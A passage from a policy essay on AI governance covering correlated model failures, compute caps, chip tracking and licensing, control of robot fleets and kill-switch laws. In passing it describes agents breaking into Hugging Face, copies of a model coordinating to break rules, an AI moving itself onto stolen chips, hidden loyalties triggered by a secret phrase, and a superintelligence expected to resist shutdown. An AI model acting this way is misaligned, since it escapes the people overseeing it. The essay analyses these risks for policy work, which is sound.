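where k is the number of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even a thousand models would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

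Human annotators did better on the same measure, at about 5.8 effective votes. However, Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and some of those questions have more than one defensible answer. This scoring method probably favours the human panels.

A similar problem affects the highest correlation in this research. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For people, it cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier work. But if three forecasters each sensibly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three are wrong in the same direction without sharing any flaw. The 0.77 figure therefore overstates how much the models share flaws. The human figures also come from different questions.

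Correlations between pairs of models also can't show how often every model fails at once, which is the figure that matters most for a national disaster. Chen proves this and also measured the rate directly. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. A mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

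When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with a list of possible answers, at least one model got each question right. When he removed the lists, every model failed on the same 10 questions. With many models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. An AI system running a power grid doesn't choose from a list, so multiple-choice tests probably make a group of models look safer than it is.

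### When several imperfect checks still help

The rule for combining answers can matter as much as the number of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

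A chokepoint could use that fact by requiring all 15 models to agree. A wrong answer would then get through on at most 1.6% of the questions, but a single mistaken model could block a correct one. That may be acceptable for disconnecting a city from the grid, which operators should rarely do anyway, but a hospital that applied the same rule to every prescription could not function.

Engineers were trying to get the same protection from separately written programs long before AI could write code. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than would be expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed on 429 of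 a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Combining the programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, an average group would have failed less than once. Many shared failures came from parts of the instructions that were difficult or ambiguous. Similarly, ten suppliers can all build the same fault into their robots if a regulator gives them the same unclear safety standard.

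In another test of AI-written programs, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was less than 30%.

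Buyers may be able to choose suppliers whose models are less likely to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by running their answers to everyday prompts through a compression program, which can shrink two models' answers more when they share patterns. Pairs that shared fewer patterns were somewhat less likely to give the same wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen this way made about 10% fewer mistakes under majority vote than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but a government could get it without access to the models' code.

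These studies measure honest mistakes on tests. A regulator would also need to know whether one hacking technique works on several suppliers' systems and whether their models would misbehave under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) suggests this could happen if developers rely on safety techniques with the same weaknesses. Its analysis is exploratory, and it recommends more research into techniques that are likely to fail for different reasons.

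### The case for keeping powerful tools in few hands

People who favour containment, which would let only a few closely watched organisations hold the most powerful AI, worry mainly about the bottom row of the first table. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if powerful AI spreads widely, terrorists and rogue states can misuse it. More groups could also develop advanced AI themselves, so more would have to agree to any pause.

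Suppose each holder of a dangerous tool has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that nobody else can stop. The yearly risk is about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with 1,000. Checks and balances among the holders don't help in this example, because any one of them can cause the catastrophe alone.

Spreading tools out also makes mistakes harder to correct. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in an afternoon, but it can't recall copies that other people hold. Training could also be spread out. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe methods for training one model across several data centres or on volunteers' computers. Such projects would be harder for a government to detect and shut down. But Kryś and colleagues also think decentralised AI could reduce harmful concentrations of power.

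In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht supports several decentralised proposals but thinks it would be almost impossible for governments to regain control once it has been spread out. He compares this to the internet, where the US government mostly failed to regain powers it had given up to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates web addresses. He also agrees with critics that these proposals, unlike reliable alignment, are not a plan for preventing catastrophe.

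Finally, dividing ownership does little to lower the risk if the machines all run the same model and act alike, as robots fooled by the same poster would. For calculating the risk, a thousand such robots with a thousand owners are much closer to one controller than to a thousand. Tieman and Markou warn that near-identical agents can fail together, and cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated and few refused.

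### The reply that nobody can overpower the rest

Supporters of dispersal answer that containment requires everyone to trust whoever holds the tools. *All Watched Over*, a blog post by an AI safety researcher, argues that no one, not even a well-behaved AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. The researcher points to the United States, which he thinks has prospered through checks and balances without needing every president to be a saint. He accepts that the risks are real but thinks pursuing perfect safety would fail and take away people's freedom.

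Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, develop a similar idea for institutions. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside the people, the state and businesses, and want each to be able to check the others. They claim that some AI systems now make decisions and coordinate activity on a scale that used to require an organisation, but not that AI systems are persons.

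The argument for spreading control out is strongest when attackers need overwhelming force. If ten groups have equally capable AI and one tries to seize power, it faces nine others. If one group has AI far beyond anyone else's, it may face no effective opposition, which is also why AI-enabled coups are a concern. But even when there are nine other groups, they have to notice the attempt, agree to resist it and act in time. They could do that against an army of robots marching on the capital. They might also develop a vaccine against an engineered virus within months, but many people would have died by then.

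Containment can also fail all at once. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls preventing the spread of AI brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a spy steals the closely guarded model, a country that relied on its secrecy may have no other protection. The alternative is resilience, meaning defences throughout society, such as better-protected hospitals and quicker detection of disease. Enforcing containment could also centralise control, which would recreate part of the danger it was meant to remove.

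The two sides disagree less about the ban than these arguments suggest. A government can divide the remote controls of a robot fleet among ten companies without giving any of them a more powerful model. Attacking a whole country with robots takes many robots at once, so dividing control reduces that risk if the controllers are reasonably independent. Designing a poison takes only one capable model and one malicious user, so limiting the model's ability or restricting who can use it is safer against that risk. The two sides conflict over tools that serve both defence and attack, such as AI that finds weaknesses in software. Defenders need it to repair their own systems, but an attacker can succeed by finding a single system that nobody has repaired.

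### Evidence that could settle the dispute

An experiment could settle some of the disagreement. Testers could take ten companies' robots, develop an attack on one and try it unchanged on the other nine. Dividing the fleet would give little protection if the attack worked on eight of them, but the companies would be close to independent if it worked on only one. The same test could show whether buying models from different developers helps, or whether the companies also need different chips and update systems, which the existing studies of exam questions can't show.

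A second experiment could test whether copies of one model act together when different people own them. Researchers could give a thousand isolated copies the same chance to break a rule and count how many do. They could then let the copies exchange messages and count again. If the number rose sharply, keeping the copies from communicating would matter much more than having different people own them.

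For misuse, the most useful figure would be the chance that one holder causes harm the others can't stop. If a single trusted holder has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, spreading the tool to 100 holders lowers the risk only if each has less than about a 0.01% chance. Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, but researchers could run exercises in which one team uses a powerful model to attack a copy of a hospital network and another uses the same model to defend it. If the defenders usually stopped the attack before patients would have been harmed, that would favour dispersal for this kind of tool. But if one attack in a hundred could shut down every hospital, that would favour containment, even if the defenders stopped the other 99.

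## How the rules could be enforced

A cap on computing is easier to enforce than most limits on software, because inspectors can count chips and only a few companies make them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues add that large AI projects are hard to hide and that a government can deny particular users chips. A government that controlled computing could therefore see who was developing powerful AI, influence who got the means to do so, and stop developers who broke the rules.

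The ban on embedded centralised control lacks this advantage, because a channel for remote commands can be a few lines of software in any product, from a bus to a battery. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the products themselves.

### From the chip factory to the finished model

Inspectors could check compliance with a cap at five stages.

| Stage | What an inspector could see | What a violator would have to hide | Who must cooperate |
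|---|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | Chips leaving a small number of factories | A factory, or part of its output | Chip designers, factories, equipment makers and their governments |
| Sale | Serial numbers, buyers and deliveries | The real buyer or destination | Sellers, resellers and customs officers |
| Data centre | Buildings, power use, heat and chip counts | A large and constant demand for electricity | Data-centre owners and power companies |
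| Training run | Code, data, logs and network traffic | What the chips are computing | The developer and the data-centre operator |
| Release and use | Published models and customer accounts | Private copies and their purpose | Developers, cloud companies and users |

Chip manufacture is the easiest stage to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies are involved. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can produce the type used in most AI chips. Two or three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data quickly. Inspectors could recognise AI chips by this memory and by their circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers,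 so they could mostly leave phone chips alone. Building a secret factory would be extremely difficult. But China has an emerging chip industry, and inspectors could not monitor it without China's consent.

Chips are harder to track once companies sell them. US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China, which Megaspeed denies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of chips, a record of every change of owner, and identity checks on buyers. A register would show that a company in Singapore bought a chip, but to learn whether the chip is still there, someone has to visit or the chip has to report its location.

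Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 of these chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly the same as a home charger for an electric car.

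An inspector standing beside the machines can't see what they are computing. Network traffic gives some clues, because chips using 2025 methods exchanged far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. To be more certain, the inspector needs to see the developer's code, data and logs, which the developer may regard as its most valuable secrets. California's SB 27 would rely on companies' own unchecked figures until October 2028.

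Once a developer has released an open-weight model, enforcement comes too late. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, enforcement depends on knowing what customers do with it. AI companies already look for users who try to design biological weapons, but it is much harder to tell whether a model is doing research that would help to create superintelligence. Scher and colleagues assumed in their plan that, as of August 2025, models did not seem capable enough for this to matter much. That assumption is out of date, since SB 27 is a response to models that already do part of this research. The researchers accept that once such models exist, governments would need more invasive methods to control their use as well as their training.

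### Functions built into the chip

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips themselves reported or restricted how people used them.

The simplest such function is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back, so it can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. They could, though, try to extract the key and answer from another computer in Singapore, or keep the chip offline.

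Chips could also be designed to exchange data at high speed only within a fixed group. A group of 1,000 chips like those in the earlier training example would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but it could still run a finished model for customers. Better methods of distributed training would weaken the limit, because developers could then combine many groups despite the slow connections between them.

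A metered licence works like prepaid electricity. A regulator issues a signed code that allows one chip to perform, say, 10^21 operations, and the chip stops when it has used them up. "Offline licensing" means the chip can check the code without an internet connection. In the training example, each chip would use up its licence in 29 days, so the 174-day run would need six sets of licences, and the regulator could refuse any of them. But a meter doesn't show what the operations were for, so a company could obtain licences for its chatbot and use them to train a new model.

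Speed limits would slow chips, either permanently or for certain kinds of work. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors restrict a chip's operations per second, the speed of its memory or the precision of its arithmetic, so that it could run models but would be poor at training them. This works only if someone also counts the chips, since 20,000 chips at a tenth of normal speed can do as much as 2,000 at full speed.

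The most ambitious function would provide evidence of what a company had trained. The chips would save a snapshot of the model at regular intervals and sign a record of it. An inspector could then pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculation from one snapshot to the next, and compare the result with the record. If the company had lied about 5% of the intervals, checking ten of them would expose the lie about 40% of the time, and checking 60 would do so about 95% of the time. In a run with 1,000 intervals, those 60 checks would take 6% of the original computing. Matching results would show that the declared run took place, but not that the company trained nothing else. The inspector would have to account for how every chip was used at all times to rule that out.

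Most of these functions exist only as designs. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Operators can slow down today's chips or join them with slow cables, but they can reverse both changes when no inspector is watching. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose plan includes metered licences and fixed groups, concede that not all their measures are ready, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

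Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners evade remote monitoring. Drawing on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and others, they estimate that developing functions that could withstand a capable government cheating in secret would take two to five years. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Manufacturers would then need about four years to replace the existing chips, although the researchers hope engineers could modify the old ones in one or two years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off. A function that lets an authority stop chips remotely could also be abused.

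### American chip-security law in late 2026

The United States may soon require some form of location check. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass three bills within days as part of the annual defence act. The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The third bill is the Match Act. Together, the bills target sales of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

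A year earlier, Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, supported by the White House, to remove a similar measure from the defence act. This time Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act might not require any new function in a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips but lets the department choose the mechanism. Location signals and "periodic" visits by auditors would both qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can move the evidence before a visit unless it is random or at very short notice. Rehman also thinks one year is too long and wants officials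 to act well before the deadline.

Companies disagree about whether tracking is possible, at least in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would be closer to the metered licence. Under that bill, nobody could operate an advanced chip without a licence, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect.

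These bills would do little to enforce a cap inside the United States. The March version of the Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the country or change hands abroad. It would help show whether a chip had reached China, but not what an American company trained with the chips in its own data centres.

### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its former name. Their draft treaty shows how much a worldwide cap would require. The United States and China would lead a coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would do the daily work, but either country could veto its decisions.

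The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same ceiling as in *Taking control*. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing it would use, and use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it began. Smaller runs would need no approval. Companies could keep running the models they already had, including those trained above the ceiling, but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. The technical body could make exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

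Within 120 days, each country would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would be affected. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them over the internet. Countries would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

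The researchers chose 16 partly because of how long a small group of chips would take to break the rules. They estimate that it would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. A cheat with 100 hidden groups could reach the ceiling in about a week if the groups worked together without losing efficiency. The draft therefore treats chips as one group if they are networked to work together, wherever they are.

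Like *The Closing Window*, the treaty would restrict research that could weaken its ceiling. The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to follow many of them. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers would be harder to find, especially if working on an entirely different approach to AI.

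Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. It may be difficult to separate from research on general models, because a method that halves the cost of training a chemistry model might do the same for a general one.

A country suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions" against any country, including one that had never signed. These could include computer sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was proportionate.

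The Executive Council has to approve each of these inspections by consensus, so while it consists of the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A threat to bomb data centres is also less believable against a country with nuclear weapons. The treaty would therefore probably restrain a small country better than either of the two countries with the most advanced AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest introducing it in stages.

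### Checking for embedded central control

Inspectors enforcing the ban on embedded centralised control would have to find out who can command a machine. For example, if a company wanted to sell 50,000 delivery robots in a country where no single party may command more than 500, inspectors would have to check that neither the company nor anyone else could command more than 500 of them.

The company would first submit the robot's design and software for review. The reviewer would list every part that can receive instructions from outside, find out who holds each key, and work out how many robots each key can reach. Regulators already review cars and aircraft before sale. But a dishonest company would leave a secret channel out of its documents. To make that harder, the reviewer could buy a robot from an ordinary customer and check that its software matches the submitted code.

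Next, testers could look for channels that the documents don't mention. They could isolate the robot, as Ruter did with its buses, and send it commands through each connection in turn. This is practical today and would find most ordinary channels. It would not find one that responds only to a secret 128-bit code, because there are about 3 × 10^38 possible codes, and trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. As with tests of a model's abilities, a clean result can't prove that no hidden channel exists.

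The law could require separate approval keys for the rare occasions when the company has to command the whole fleet. Five independent organisations might each hold a key, and the robots would obey a fleet-wide command only if at least three had signed it. The cryptography is well established, and an inspector can test the system by signing a command with two keys and checking that the robots reject it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests a similar arrangement for risky training runs, and the MIRI draft's requirement for two inspectors follows the same principle.

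Such a system can still fail. If all five key holders work for the same boss, he effectively has all the keys. The company could also send the same command to 500 robots at a time, and reach the whole fleet with 100 commands. The limit would therefore have to apply to all the commands one party sends within, say, a day, combined, and the count would have to be kept somewhere the company couldn't alter it.

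Audits for hidden loyalties are the least mature of these methods. An auditor could give a model thousands of pairs of requests that differ only in who benefits, such as checking two versions of a contract, one with a hidden clause that favours the developer and one where the clause favours a competitor. If the model reports the clause less often when it favours the developer, the auditor has found a bias. But such a test might never reveal a loyalty that appears only during a coup or after a secret phrase. Looking inside the model can't settle the matter either. Scher and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers, and that nobody can say with certainty why it made a particular choice.

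Auditors could at least measure how well they detect hidden loyalties. One team could secretly train loyalties into 20 of 100 models, and another could try to identify them. If the second team found only eight, a government would know not to rely on an audit that found nothing. Even finding all 20 would show only that the team could detect the kinds of loyalty the first team had thought of.

Governments could begin with procurement rules, since they can set conditions for what they buy without regulating the whole market. An army could refuse any drone whose maker had not allowed a design review, or whose updates needed only one signature. Where private owners depend on a public network, its operator can also enforce the rules by refusing connections, as Lithuania's grid operators do with solar farms. Neither method would cover a private company's own fleet of robots, so the ban would eventually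 need inspectors with legal powers. They would have far more manufacturers to check than inspectors of AI chips would, although the law could exempt small fleets.

### Whether a worldwide cap is enforceable

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that global bans on AI can't be enforced. This is a reasonable objection, because every country capable of building advanced AI would have to comply, and each would have commercial and military reasons to cheat. Governments would also need to find hardware already scattered around the world. Enforcement might have to go as far as MIRI's own plan, which includes tracking researchers and possibly bombing data centres.

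Supporters reply that few companies make the chips, so a country that broke the rules could lose its supply and would need years to build its own factories. This argument is strong for chips that haven't been made yet, but weaker for those already in use. If the world had ten million AI chips like those in the training example and inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, provided their owner could hide them together or train efficiently across many sites. Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips because the danger depends on the number left unmonitored, not their share of the total.

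Nuclear weapons offer a mixed precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and most historians would credit it with limiting the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. A cap on AI meant to slow most developers could succeed despite a few exceptions. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI fears, enforcement would have to prevent every exception, which it has not done for nuclear weapons.

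## Why enforcing a cap creates central control

A cap on AI needs an authority that can monitor, license and stop large-scale computing. If that authority relies on inspectors and courts, its power is centralised but not embedded, because people can still refuse its orders. If engineers build the same powers into the chips, the authority can use them without the agreement of anyone at the data centre. A regulator that can disable millions of chips by withholding a signature has the embedded centralised control that the ban forbids.

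Such chips appeal to supporters of a strict cap because inspectors can't watch every site. Aguirre's comparison of AI computing with enriched uranium makes inspection look easier than it is. Once inspectors have tracked uranium to a power station, they don't need to monitor the people who use the electricity. But customers' work runs on the AI chip itself, so a regulator has to look at that work to know what the chip is being used for.

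### A chip that needs permission to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without a valid "operating license", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips, and each needs a new signed licence from the same agency every 30 days.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Under the licence system, those chips would have stopped working within a month of the agency refusing to renew their licences. An AI system that had copied itself onto stolen chips would lose them in the same way. If the agency caught a company training an illegal model on 20,000 chips like those in the earlier example, the company could perform at most another 2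 × 10^25 FLOP before its licences ran out, about a sixth of the 174-day run. With 90-day licences, it could finish about half the run.

However, short licences make accidents worse. If renewal dates were spread evenly and an attack shut down the agency's servers for a week, about 2.3 million chips would be idle by the end of it, including some that hospitals depend on. With 90-day licences, the figure would be about 780,000. Gomes suggests that a chip that misses a check-in should lose some of its abilities instead of shutting down. That would help the hospitals, but a cheat could also keep using the remaining abilities.

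The agency could also misuse its power. Without seizing any computers, it could refuse licences to a company whose owner criticises the president, or delay them for a firm that competes with the president's friends. Gomes lists surveillance of legitimate research, suppression of competitors and politically motivated refusals among the dangers. He also cites Lennart Heim's warning that even allied countries might avoid chips that someone else can switch off. They have reason to worry, since the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters. Many countries already depend on foreign companies for advanced AI, and the licence could make them depend on a foreign government too.

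The harm a thief could do with the agency's signing key depends on the chips' design. If the chips accept only permission to run, the thief can't stop any of them but can sell licences to people who want to break the cap. If they also accept an order to stop, the thief could halt all ten million. In either case, the agency would have to replace the key. Chips that can't accept a new key would remain open to forged licences for as long as they worked. Chips that can accept one need another key to authorise the change, and someone could steal that key too. If the agency stopped signing licences in the meantime, honest users' chips would go idle while the thief's customers kept computing.

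### Nvidia's objection and the Clipper chip

Nvidia rejected remote shutdown functions in an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. He was responding to Chinese concerns as well as American proposals. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that a Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its AI chips.

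In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber calls building backdoors and kill switches into chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argues that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can disable a whole system, and that a kill switch deliberately adds such a weakness. CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars also use Nvidia's chips, he notes. He does not object to a function like "find my phone", because the phone's owner chooses and controls it. He compares a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

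Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers are less likely to buy chips that the US government can turn off. Reber also discusses secret backdoors and kill switches together, although a law could require a licence system that every buyer knows about. That would answer his complaint that users don't know about the controls, but the agency's key would still be a single target for attackers.

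Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted users' communications strongly but let the government read them through "key escrow", where someone else keeps a copy of the key for the authorities. Reber says researchers found fundamental flaws that could have let malicious parties tamper with the software. He adds that the stored keys created a central weakness and that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

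The comparison with AI chips is only partly fair. Someone who stole Clipper keys could read private messages, whereas someone who stole a licensing key would gain control over computing but wouldn't automatically see anyone's data. Still, both systems have a valuable central key that could be stolen, and foreign buyers would probably distrust both.

Gomes draws a different lesson from the same decade, when the US government also tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because people could copy the code. He thinks published AI models are like that code, so governments should control the chips instead. Both lessons can be right. Chips are easier to control than software, which is why whoever controls them has so much power.

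### Howard and Pope on concentrated power

Nvidia's objection is mainly about security. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) worries more about the people who would lawfully hold the power. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most advanced models, possibly enforced through licences.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore limit the public to a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, instead of the model itself. The few people with full access would have much more power than everyone else, and they could widen the gap by using the model to build better ones. People who wanted power would steal the model, spend perhaps $100 million to train their own, or seek jobs at the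 companies and agencies that controlled access. Howard thinks the licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Howard's objection is strong against a licence that lets a few companies build what others may not. It applies less to a ceiling that binds everyone, because then nobody can lawfully have a model above it. It therefore applies more to *Taking control*, which allows a single institution to exceed the ceiling, than to Aguirre's proposal. California's waiting period might narrow the gap Howard describes, since it would delay a company's own researchers but not its customers. But each of these rules still needs a body to enforce it, and Howard's point about the board applies to that body too.

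He also doubts that enforcement could stop at data centres. Gaming computers use the same kind of processor as data centres, and their owners could train a model together over the internet. A complete ban would therefore mean monitoring people's personal computers, which he considers unacceptable.

Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. For example, companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some connections would need safety checks first. These disclosures would be very useful to inspectors enforcing a ban on central control. But Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful has not held up well, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still being tested. A rule about products in use would probably have applied too late. He also argued that there was plenty of time, but the 2023 estimate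 he cited, a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043, now looks much too low.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in the same year that AI tends to centralise power even without regulation. A developer can erase a model's memory of a failed argument and try another as often as it likes, which an employer can't do with an employee. The developer also chooses everything the model learns from. Rich organisations can afford the most computing, so they could turn money directly into very loyal intelligence. Pope thinks societies have depended on rulers being unable to do this.

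He thinks regulation can also spread power. In his view, a pause that bound all the leading companies would let others catch up, whereas one that bound only half of them would help the other half pull ahead. He is most worried about rules that give some people lasting access to much better AI than everyone else, and about approval panels with wide discretion. He asks readers to imagine that the US government had gained the power to disconnect any computer when ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was new. Few people would have minded at the time, but the same power would now be a formidable tool of censorship.

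Pope also points out that a panel whose authority ends when someone solves alignment has a reason never to recognise a solution. He would limit the panel to narrow safety questions and have it use objective measurements as far as possible to judge them. A fixed computing ceiling fits that advice better than the powers SB 27 would give California officials to slow AI in other ways.

His argument relies partly on AI remaining easy to control, which the Hugging Face attack makes harder to believe. If he is wrong about that, people need an off-switch more, but they still have to decide who should control it.

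### The demand for an off-switch

Many companies and politicians want people to be able to stop a dangerous AI system. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, would require them to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Gomes notes that principles on AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also call for ways to override AI systems and take them out of service safely. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That principle doesn't settle which humans should be in control, so a dictator with an off-switch for every AI system in the country would satisfy it.

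In 2026 Alex Sobel, the British MP behind the bill to ban superintelligence, drafted an emergency power as an amendment to a cyber security bill. Under Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, a minister could order the shutdown of a data centre or AI systems running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and practise for an emergency. Refusing to meet these requirements would be a crime.

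The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. These safeguards are serious, but they mostly work after the shutdown. If a minister closed a data centre that hosted an opposition party's campaign four days before an election, the report to Parliament could lawfully arrive after the vote.

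Whether this power counts as embedded depends on the equipment. If the minister has to telephone the operator, whose staff turn off the machines, someone can still refuse, though they may be prosecuted. If the equipment lets the minister turn off every data centre directly, the amendment creates the sort of channel the ban is meant to prevent.

Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government opposed the idea on 11 September 2026, so it is unlikely to become law. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the government as saying that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British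 kill switch would do little against superintelligent systems built in America.

This is a fair criticism of a national switch as a defence against superintelligence. A switch could still help if an ordinary AI agent in a British data centre were attacking British hospitals. But protecting against systems anywhere in the world would require a switch that worked worldwide, and whoever held it would have far more power than a British minister. Sobel accepts in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the power has limits, and he expects a superintelligent system to resist being shut down.

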